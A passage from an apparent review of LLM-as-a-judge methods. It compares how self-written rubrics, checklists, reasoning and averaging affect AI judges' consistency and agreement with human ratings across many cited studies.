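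*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same pattern for prompts and models, using simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. Repeat runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94). But the relative coefficient for a single score was only 0.74 when Kishore counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

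Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the rubrics share, such as a preference for length, and the formula counts that bias as a real difference between answers. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.50 in the example comes from length and is unrelated to quality. With enough draws, both coefficients approach 1, yet a fifth of the variance in the averaged scores still comes from length.

Kishore built a bias toward longer responses into the simulation. The average AI score over four prompts and three models had a relative coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score. It also included an extra 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of response length. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with response length.

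When the judge writes a separate rubric for each request, differences in severity between rubrics can affect the ranking. A poem may score higher than a tax summary only because its rubric was more lenient. In the exam example, every answer was scored with the same rubrics, so severity did not affect the ranking. If severity had counted as error there, the coefficient for a single draw would have been 0.53 instead of 0.56. The loss would be greater if severity varied more between rubrics, as it might when the requests have little in common. Pairwise judging avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same request using the same rubric.

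Whether differences between rubrics count as error is debatable. Kishore argues that rewording a prompt produces another version of the same instrument, but adding a criterion creates a new one. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view. It tests seven judges by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms to the instructions, and treats larger changes, such as reordering a rubric's items, as creating a new instrument that needs its own test. Its method estimates each response's underlying quality separately from the way a given prompt turns quality into scores. This is used to check each judge's consistency, and only judges that pass are then compared with people. The check also requires a reliability of at least 0.7, although Zhu points out that this figure depends partly on the spread of the responses.

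Whether variation between a judge's rubrics counts as error depends on how people use the judge. A developer who generates ten rubrics, picks one and keeps it has chosen a measuring instrument. But if the judge writes a new rubric for each scoring request, the person asking has no say in which criteria apply. Two people who submit the same response can then get different scores by chance, which is error from their point of view.

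### How much a new rubric changes the score

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured this directly. They scored patches (changes to a program's code) without running tests. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and wrote a weighted list of yes/no criteria, usually about ten, before seeing any patches. GPT-5.4 then marked each patch against the list. The score was the weighted share of criteria that the patch met, from 0 to 1.

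The researchers took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests, and used four patches for each. To measure the judge's own inconsistency, they had it score every patch five times with one rubric. Then they generated three new rubrics per task and had the judge score the patches with each.

| | Same rubric, new run | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Typical standard deviation of scores | 0.020 | 0.081 |
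| Kendall's tau between two rankings of the four patches | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Changing the rubric moved scores about four times as much as running the judge again. On a larger set of 1,451 patches for the same tasks, the scores that two rubrics gave to the same patch differed by 0.11 on average, or roughly one criterion in a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria.

The rankings also differed between rubrics. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.74 means that two rubrics ranked about 13% of patch pairs in opposite orders, compared with 2% for two runs of one rubric. Three of the four patches were the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring submissions in an earlier round, so they should have been fairly easy to rank. Patches of similar quality would probably switch order more often.

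Averages over many tasks were much steadier. Gerek and colleagues checked how often a patch that had passed the real tests outscored one that had failed them on the same task. The rate was between 82% and 84% with each of the three sets of rubrics. One rubric per task may therefore be enough to compare two coding systems on hundreds of tasks, because the errors largely cancel, but they don't cancel when a developer is deciding whether to accept a single patch.

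Letting the judge reason more did not make it more consistent. With medium reasoning effort, the standard deviation for repeated runs of the same rubric rose from 0.020 to 0.030, and the judge used about ten times as many tokens. This part of the study measured only repeatability, so the judge may still have become more accurate.

One model wrote these rubrics and another applied them, so they were not strictly self-written. A judge may apply criteria more consistently when they are in its own words, but that would not make the criteria more stable. The experiment also had no judge that scored without a rubric. It therefore shows that new rubrics add a lot of variation compared with a fixed rubric, but not whether the total variation is higher or lower than with no rubric.

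### One model's rubric in other judges' hands

Siro and colleagues studied agreement within and between models in an experiment called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics for four tasks: chatbot help, casual dialogue, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. Each rubric covered a whole task, so the results are weak evidence about judges that write new criteria for each case.

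To test each model's consistency, the researchers had it apply the same rubric twice, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. The table shows how often the two scores matched, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Model's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot help | 75% | 78% |
| Casual dialogue | 76% | 85% |
| News summaries | 63% | 60% |
| Biomedical summaries | 64% | 60% |

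The averages over all four tasks are 69% for the models' own rubrics and 71% for the human-written ones. These figures don't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own rubrics more effectively than human ones. The comparison is rough, since the rubrics contain different criteria and may use different scales, but it shows no sign that a model is especially consistent when applying criteria it wrote itself.

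The model reused one rubric, so the test also doesn't capture how its rubrics vary from one attempt to the next. Another part of the study suggests that this variation could matter. When the models writing the criteria saw good and bad sample outputs as well as the task description, the share of Llama's criteria that matched a human criterion rose from 73% to 94%, while GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 68%.

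Agreement between models depended heavily on the task. When all five models scored dialogue replies with Llama's rubric, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the rubric's five criteria. With GPT-4o's rubric, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, the correlation was no higher than 0.20 for any criterion in either rubric, and it was close to zero for some, including GPT-4o's criterion for correct use of terminology.

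Siro and colleagues' explanation is that models share a sense of what makes conversation flow but differ in their biomedical knowledge. This is plausible because a judge cannot apply "Is the summary accurate?" consistently if it doesn't know the facts. But correlations can also be low when the summaries are all of similar quality, as Zhu's simulations showed for a related statistic. The weakness also appears with human-written rubrics, where the models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 on dialogue but only −0.09 to 0.30 on biomedical summaries.

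The five judges used the same rubric in all these comparisons between models. If each had written its own, they would also have disagreed about what to look for.

### Three judges, three rubrics

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 write rubrics independently and judge responses from WritingBench, a collection of writing prompts in English and Chinese. In their procedure, called MERG, each judge first writes down what it knows about the type of text, then lists biases it might fall into, such as favouring confident prose. It then writes a rubric with five dimensions specific to the task and scores the response on each.

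The researchers then removed the judges' independence step by step. The table shows the average correlation between judges for responses by two models.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five dimensions | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Precomputed rubrics, reused at every temperature | 0.59 | 0.59 |

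When each judge wrote its rubric independently, the correlation averaged only about 0.24. Sharing the names of the dimensions more than doubled it, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria under those names. Sharing the whole rubric added almost nothing further. The whole-rubric figures cover only Gemini and GPT-5.1, which had correlations of 0.59 and 0.68 with only the names shared, and 0.61 and 0.65 when they used Claude's rubric.

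But sharing the names also changed what the judges were scoring. The shared dimensions were content, style, structure, language and creativity, while the independent rubrics had dimensions made for the task, such as "Atmospheric Dread Construction" and "Restraint in Revelation" for a Gothic horror story. The judges may have agreed more because they used the same dimensions, or because broad dimensions bring out a general impression they already share. Giving all the judges the same five specific names could separate these explanations.

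The correlation of 0.24 is low partly because the rubrics differ in severity. Each judge writes a separate rubric for every prompt, and the correlations are calculated across responses to different prompts. If Claude writes a strict rubric for the horror story and a lenient one for a patent application, its scores change for reasons unrelated to quality, and its correlation with the other judges falls. These differences in severity would not affect a choice between two responses to the same prompt, so the judges would probably agree more on such choices than 0.24 suggests.

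The same issue affects a result that Song and colleagues call a paradox. They compared 32 models using WritingBench's ordinary checklist, which all the judges shared. Pairs of judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses had a correlation of only 0.72. Generalizability theory predicts a gap like this, because each model's average covers 100 responses, so most of the errors cancel, and the models varied widely, from nearly incoherent (1.2 out of 10) to good (7.8). The gap doesn't show that the agreement is an illusion, but it does show that a reliable leaderboard is not enough reason to trust the score of a single response.

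### Does lower agreement mean deeper judgement?

Song and colleagues think much of the agreement among judges is an illusion. In their view, judges with a shared checklist agree because they all reward fluent, well-formatted and confident writing. They think a judge that has to use its own knowledge looks at the substance, where the judges really differ.

The best-known example in the MERG paper is a pitch deck for an education company in China. With the ordinary checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3. With MERG, Gemini stayed at 9.9, while Claude gave 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Claude and GPT-5.1 both criticized the deck for ignoring a 2021 policy banning for-profit school tutoring and for financial projections that contradicted each other. If the projections do contradict each other, a good reviewer should catch that. The policy criticism is less clear, because the paper's main text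 describes a school tutoring business, but both judges' comments in the appendix describe a vocational education company, which the ban might not cover.

In another case, a financial report contained invented figures. All three judges noticed this and, using their own rubrics, scored the report between 4.5 and 4.7. Judges with independent rubrics can therefore agree when a fault is plain. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how often the judges' extra criticisms were right.

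The study has no human labels, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show that judges with their own rubrics were more accurate. Judges would also agree less if they wrote arbitrary criteria or applied unfamiliar ones badly. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need experts to mark the serious errors in a set of responses, and could then count how many the judges found with each method. The paper's only outside check is a preliminary run that trained a reward model on its scores.

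Song and colleagues report that MERG raised agreement by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing but lowered it by 0.06 in literature. They take this as further evidence against noise, which they argue should lower agreement in every field. But the amount of rubric noise may vary by field. Three models are likely to write similar criteria for an abstract because academic writing has well-known conventions, while their criteria for a short story may differ almost at random because a story can succeed in many ways. Noise from rubric draws would then produce much the same pattern.

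These changes by subject are also hard to reconcile with the overall fall in agreement, which was 0.14 for one model's responses and 0.22 for the other's. The paper places finance and politics between literature and academic writing, so agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any subject it discusses. An overall correlation can fall further than the correlations within subjects if the judges also disagree about which subjects deserve higher scores, but the paper does not report whether this happened.

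Song and colleagues also report conflicting average correlations for what appears to be the same procedure, MERG. The averages are 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for Qwen3-235B in the comparison with the ordinary checklist, but 0.22 and 0.25 in the experiment on shared dimensions. Temperature does not seem to explain the difference, because the first comparison still averages 0.38 at the highest setting. Independent rubrics lowered agreement either way, but if the higher figures are right, the drop was far smaller than the headline result suggests.

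The paper's claim that sharing the dimension names "restores 62% of total agreement" is misleading. Averaged over the two models, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.62, and the percentage seems to come from this calculation:

(0.62 − 0.24) ÷ 0.62 = 0.62, before rounding

The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.62 for responses by two models, which is clearer than stating the change as a percentage. The increase makes up 62% of the final correlation, but "restores" suggests the share of lost agreement that came back. The ordinary checklist gave an average correlation of about 0.66 on the two models, so sharing the names recovered (0.62 − 0.24) ÷ (0.66 − 0.24), or about 90% of the loss. Neither percentage is the share of agreement that comes from the rubric's structure, because correlations do not divide into parts that way. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance two judges have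 in common, and by that measure the increase makes up about 85% of the final figure.

### Clearer criteria without human labels

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim tested whether ambiguous criteria cause judges to disagree. They used five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split the guidelines human annotators had used into separate clauses, and the judges applied every clause to some practice items. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most. It saw the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human scores. For some clauses, it could also attach examples of a clear pass and a clear fail.

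Rewriting of any kind might raise agreement, so Han and Kim made a control version in which Opus rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, and counted a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Data | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
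| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Casual dialogue | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. This was 0.074 higher than with the random rewrites, so choosing the disputed clauses made a difference. Agreement with experts did not detectably change, although the interval is consistent with a small gain or loss.

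On the other two sets, neither measure met the study's criteria. The interval for medical conversations suggests that agreement with physicians fell, but the fall was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Opus had edited only 5 of the 34 medical criteria, which applied to 15% of the items, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect there.

On all three sets, the judges agreed slightly better with people after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones. The differences were between 0.007 and 0.022, and all the intervals included zero, so this may be chance. Han and Kim have a reasonable explanation for why targeted edits might not help. Suppose a clause says that a summary should contain "important" information. Some annotators' guidelines may mean the main events, and others whatever a reader would find useful. An editor without human labels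 can pick one meaning and get every judge to follow it, but it has no evidence of which one the annotators had in mind, and neither does a judge that writes its own rubric.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In preliminary checks, a response could meet one medical criterion only if it did not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting only of such questions should fail, then passed it. GPT-6 Luna also passed it, without giving a reason. The negative wording seems to have caused at least Haiku's error, and judges often write negative criteria themselves. For example, the email rubric described earlier includes a criterion that the reply avoid topics the user did not raise.

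### Agreement with each other and with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement between two AI judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person on the same responses. The main data were 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer, and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the answers with the same rubrics. The table shows the average correlations.

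| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When rating language and hallucinations, AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. On task quality, which had constraints a rater could check, the judges came closer to people and reached 88% of the human level of agreement.

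Random error alone would not produce these results. If judges and people consistently rewarded the same things, the correlation between their true scores would be close to 1. The attenuation formula gives a correlation of 0.21 ÷ √(0.36 × 0.36), or about 0.58, for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

The correlation depends on which human scores the judges are compared with. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges' task-quality scores with the average of all three people, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52. That is higher than the 0.47 between two people, but only because averaging reduces noise in the human scores, as in Uto's simulation. For a fair comparison, they held out one person at a time and compared that person and each judge with the average of the other two.

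The paper reports its results as angles. If each set of scores is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so 0° means perfect agreement and 90° means none. The first three columns below show the results for single judges, panels and people, converted back into approximate correlations. The last column is an estimate of what five people would achieve together, calculated from the agreement between two people, assuming their errors are independent.

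| Rubric | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person | Five people averaged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Averaging the judges' scores helped on all three rubrics. On task quality, the average of even two judges did better than one person. On the other two, each extra judge added less than the one before, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would match one person. For hallucinations, the predicted shortfall is less than one degree, which hardly matters in practice. The gap between five judges and five people is more serious. Averaging largely cancels people's errors but leaves the judges' shared preferences.

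The contrast between checkable and subjective rubrics is less well supported, because task quality was the only checkable rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues count hallucinations as subjective, although it seems possible to check an answer for invented facts too. The gap between judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people also varied by language, at 0.23 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu.

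A second dataset, on community health advice, gives a more extreme result. When judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. But the dataset did not identify individual human raters, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between judges and people comes from noise in the human labels.

The judges in this study used rubrics that the researchers supplied. If each judge had written its own, their errors might have varied more, and averaging their scores might have removed more of those errors. That could make a panel more accurate even though its members agreed less. Testing this requires independently written rubrics and human scores for the same responses. Song and colleagues had independently written rubrics but no human scores, and Mukherjee and colleagues had only the human scores.

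## Accuracy with and without a self-written rubric

Even with human labels, it is hard to tell whether the criteria make a judge more accurate, because writing a rubric changes three things at once. The judge produces more text before its verdict, and the extra reasoning may help by itself. It also splits one judgement into several smaller ones. Finally, it gets criteria specific to the case, such as a reminder that elderly walkers need rest breaks, and only this third change requires the judge to choose good criteria.

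A fair test would let the direct judge reason as much as the rubric-writing judge, but without writing criteria. It would also need a judge that reads the same criteria as one paragraph and gives a single verdict, to separate the effect of splitting the judgment from the effect of the criteria's content. Most experiments lack at least one of these conditions, but a few vary one part at a time.

### Reasoning, splitting and content

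*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models as judges, with their "thinking" mode switched on or off. The judges picked the better response in each pair from RewardBench, where the correct choice is known. In the rubric condition, thinking was off and the judge received a ready-made rubric for the relevant part of the benchmark. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of Qwen3-4B, the largest model tested.

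| Part of the benchmark | Direct | With a rubric | Direct, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

On difficult chat, comparing only the first two columns shows a gain of 8.8 points from the rubric but misses the larger gain of 18.7 points from thinking without one. Safety was the exception, probably because those rubrics defined correct and overcautious refusals, and a model cannot work out someone else's refusal policy by thinking harder. A judge writing its own safety rubric would also have to guess the policy. The main results do not include a judge with both a rubric and thinking, so they do not show whether a rubric helps a judge that already thinks.

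However, writing more before the verdict does not always make a judge more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric fixed and had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. In five of eight settings, judges were most accurate when the critique came after the verdict, even though it could not improve the verdict at that point. This may be because a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then follows it. The two judges were small, and the "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three larger models, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with human verdicts.

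*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the effect of splitting a judgment into separate checks. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general yes/no checks for RAGTruth, a set of answers and news summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged 160 responses, half of them faithful. With the checklist, a response had to pass every check to count as faithful.

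| Method | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses, so most of the loss came from judging each check separately and failing a response for any single "no". Under that rule, if each of ten checks independently fails 5% of good responses by mistake, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of good responses pass.

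Some of the checks were also too strict. One ruled out any conclusion the source didn't directly support, and it failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

The ten checks did less harm on SummEdits, a second set with human labels. They lowered the share of good summaries that passed from 91.1% to 76.7% and raised the share of bad ones caught from 76.0% to 83.6%. The checks should also do less harm when a judge counts passes or compares two responses than when it requires every check to pass, because an unreasonable check often fails both responses and so doesn't affect the comparison.

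In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) added one sentence to the judge's instructions for each category of task. For maths, for example, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. The judge, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, scored four responses to each request from 1 to 10. Its judgment counted as correct only if the best response alone got the highest score. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%, with the largest gains in maths (12 points) and safety (3.3 points).

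This comes close to isolating the effect of content, since the judge neither wrote a list nor answered separate questions. But ties also fell from 20.4% to 17.4%, so the sentence may have helped mainly by leading the judge to make finer distinctions in its scores. Lail and Markham wrote the sentences themselves, one per category, and a model writing criteria for each request might do better or worse.

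### Criteria kept because they worked

DeepSeek tested self-written criteria before training a judge to produce them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these criteria "principles". GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B scored responses with no principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with a filtered set. The tests were the difficult-chat part of RewardBench and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions.

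| Judge and method | Difficult chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no principles | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, own principles | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered principles | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma, no principles | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma, own principles | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma, filtered principles | 68.0% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when it wrote its own principles. Gemma gained 4.9 points on difficult chat but nothing on IFEval. The filtered principles did best in every comparison, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the right principles lead to better scores.

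The researchers made the filtered set by having GPT-4o write principles and score each case four times, then keeping the principles whose scores favored the response already known to be better. This filter can't be used on a new case, where the better response isn't known.

The filter may also keep a principle only because the better answer happens to satisfy it. If the better of two answers includes an example, the principle "gives an example" will pass even when examples hardly matter for that request. The principle then serves more as a hint about which answer is better than as a standard of quality.

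GPT-4o's gains of 1.7 and 1.5 points are small given this advantage. Either its four attempts at a case usually reached the same verdict, which would leave the filter little to choose from, or a principle that led to the right score once often failed to do so again. If the attempts usually agreed, better principles would have to be very different from the ones GPT-4o wrote; otherwise, the verdict depends only loosely on the principles.

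GPT-4o wrote all the filtered principles, so Gemma's rise from 64.0% to 68.0% reflects both the filtering and the use of a stronger model to write the principles. Testing Gemma with GPT-4o's unfiltered principles would have separated the two effects.

### Using a checklist only when the judge is unsure

In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues reported that TICK's model-written checklists brought AI judges closer to human opinion. Furuhashi and colleagues later tested when such checklists are needed, using eight judges and six ways of generating the list.

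Their control was good because both conditions involved some reasoning. Without a checklist, the judge explained its reasons before giving a verdict. With a checklist, it answered each item first. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, so it was the only judge using its own. The other seven were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

GPT-4o wrote checklists using six methods. The first produced plain yes/no questions tied to the request. The second produced half as many questions, and the third one and a half times as many. In the fourth, GPT-4o criticised and revised its first list. The fifth used TICK's instructions without their examples. The sixth instructed GPT-4o to consider possible answers as it wrote, and for a calculus problem it produced an item containing the correct derivative. Such a checklist gives a weaker judge GPT-4o's solution as well as its criteria.

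Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when it is unsure. To measure how unsure each judge was, they had it compare the responses in a pair ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. They defined its inconsistency as the number of votes for the less popular response. They used the checklist only for pairs whose inconsistency reached a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 5. With a threshold of 3, for example, a 9–1 pair keeps its direct verdict, while a 7–3 pair gets a new one with the checklist. Unlike DeepSeek's filter, this rule needs no human labels, so a developer could apply it to new cases.

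On 885 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, using checklists selectively made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. The difference was significant with all six methods for both GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, with five for Qwen2.5-7B and with three for Qwen2.5-32B. It was not significant with any method for the other four judges. With TICK's instructions, it was significant for only two of the eight judges.

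Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests at the usual 5% level, so there was probably some real improvement. However, the tests are not independent, because they use the same pairs. It is also unclear from the description which of the five thresholds the tests used, and picking the best one afterwards would exaggerate the benefit.

The improvement may not have come from the criteria either. A judge that always prefers the response it reads first will split 5–5, and the study scored such ties as half right. Any second round of judging that breaks these ties correctly more than half the time would raise accuracy. Ten more direct judgements of the uncertain pairs, perhaps with instructions to ignore the order, would have been a useful control.

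Using a checklist on every pair also tended to help a little. Having no checklist was the worst of the seven options for six of the eight judges. However, no way of generating the checklist was consistently best, and the smaller judges gained only slightly.

Selective use made no significant difference when judges scored single responses from 1 to 5. Here, a response counted as uncertain if the judge's ten scores for it varied widely. The experiment could have missed a modest gain because it had only 250 responses and noisy human labels. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at just 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones.

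Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time to find those that moved Qwen2.5-7B's scores away from the human scores. They read the 204 items with the largest effect and judged 87% of them to be reasonable things to check. A sensible criterion can therefore make a judge agree less with people, perhaps because the judge gives it more weight than they did.

### Seven judges on difficult pairs

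Sun and colleagues made a more recent comparison because they needed baselines for a method that learns criteria from human preferences. Their direct judge chose between two responses using only the request and the responses themselves. Their self-written rubrics are prompt-only, as in the email example. They used RubricBench, for which Zhang and colleagues collected pairs with misleading surface features. The table combines results from two parts of Sun and colleagues' paper.

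| Judge | Direct | Self-written rubric | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% | +3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 53.9% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% | +7.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 57.6% | −6.1 |

Average accuracy is almost identical, at 58.0% without a rubric and 58.2% with one. Some of the changes for individual judges are probably due to chance. If the two methods choose differently on 30% of the 1,147 pairs, a difference of up to about 3 points is within the usual margin of error. The changes for GPT-5.4, Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B would fall within that margin, but DeepSeek's gain and Qwen's loss would not. Writing a rubric seems to have real but opposite effects on different judges, so one model's result is little help in predicting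 another's.

The effect of self-written rubrics also varied by subject. With its own rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 44.6% to 54.7% on chat but fell from 60.0% to 48.8% on safety. Gemini's safety accuracy rose from 36.3% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 56.3% to 51.2%. All three ended up close to chance on safety, whereas the ready-made safety rubrics in the study by Jayarao and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 11 points. The two studies used different pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a safety rubric helps when its author knows the policy.

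RubricBench may also make self-written rubrics look better than they are, because its misleading pairs are designed to be hard for a judge that goes by overall impression. On three broader benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% when judging directly and 78.5% with its own rubrics. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. One of the few improvements, from 67.5% to 70.2%, was on following precise instructions, where the request supplies most of the criteria. Sun and colleagues think that the direct judge's overall impression was already good on these benchmarks, and that the rubric replaced it with something less accurate.

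*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* found even larger losses with prompt-only rubrics. It covers PPE, a large set of human preferences, and JudgeBench, which has pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Judge and test | Direct | Prompt-only rubric | Rubric written after seeing sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
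| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing, possibly in part because of ties. This method adds up the criteria that each response meets, so two responses tie if they both meet every criterion on a generic list. If ties counted as errors, accuracy could fall below 50% without the judge preferring the worse response. Sun and colleagues did not allow ties, which may be why their losses were smaller.

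The sample answers came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and were separate from the pair being judged. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 11 points over direct judging. Many of these questions have a right answer, which GPT-4o may have got from Gemini's attempts. On human preferences, where there is usually no single right answer to copy, both judges were still slightly less accurate than without a rubric.

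### Whether stronger judges gain less

In Sun and colleagues' results, stronger judges did not consistently gain less from a rubric. A strong judge might gain less because it already considers the relevant criteria, and three of the seven judges fit this explanation: GPT-OSS-120B gained 3.8 points, the more accurate Gemini-3-Flash gained 2.2, and the still more accurate GPT-5.4 lost 0.8. But GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o-mini were among the weakest judges, and both lost accuracy.

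Across all seven judges, direct accuracy and the change in accuracy have a correlation of about −0.5. Even this correlation is partly a statistical artifact, because a judge that scores higher by chance in the direct condition shows a smaller apparent gain.

Other experiments disagree on whether weaker or stronger judges gain more from a rubric. Liu and colleagues found that a rubric improved Gemma's accuracy on difficult chat but not that of the stronger GPT-4o. In the Qwen3 experiment, a rubric added 0.2 points on difficult chat for the smallest model, 3.1 for the middle one and 8.8 for the largest. Perhaps rubrics help judges of middling strength most, because very weak judges cannot apply the criteria and very strong ones do not need them. But the largest Qwen3 judge had only 4 billion parameters, and nobody has tested this explanation on one range of models with the same pairs and the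 same kind of rubric.

Explicit reasoning may help larger judges less. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares models with and without it and finds that the potential gain from choosing the better mode for each case shrinks as models grow, because larger models already judge well without reasoning. If a self-written rubric helps mostly by making the judge reason, its benefit should also shrink as models grow.

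The October 2026 results from Asgari and colleagues, which use much newer judges, suggest that strong models can still need criteria. In one task, judges assessed reports on security problems in made-up cloud systems. Without a rubric, all the judges passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that had missed a planted problem. Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of those and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. The instructions had not told the judges to check for completeness.

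Twelve checks written by Opus fixed this but made Sonnet too strict. It caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of the correct ones, because many checks required extras such as advice on how to fix the problem. Presenting the checks as a paragraph did not help here, so the problem was their content rather than their format. With six checks written by a researcher, Sonnet caught every flaw and passed 96% of correct reports.

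On the human-labelled sets, direct judging did about as well as using a short checklist and better than using a long one. But each checklist was used for a whole dataset, and a rubric written for each case might avoid some of the irrelevant requirements.

### What the step costs

Choosing between two responses directly takes one call to the model. Writing a rubric and then judging takes two, and checking each criterion separately takes many more. Five criteria and two responses require eleven calls, one to write the rubric and ten to apply it. Using rubrics selectively saves rubric calls on easy cases, but Furuhashi and colleagues' version first needs ten direct judgements to identify the hard ones.

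A developer could instead spend the same money averaging several direct scores, an alternative that Lail and Markham measured.

| Method | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
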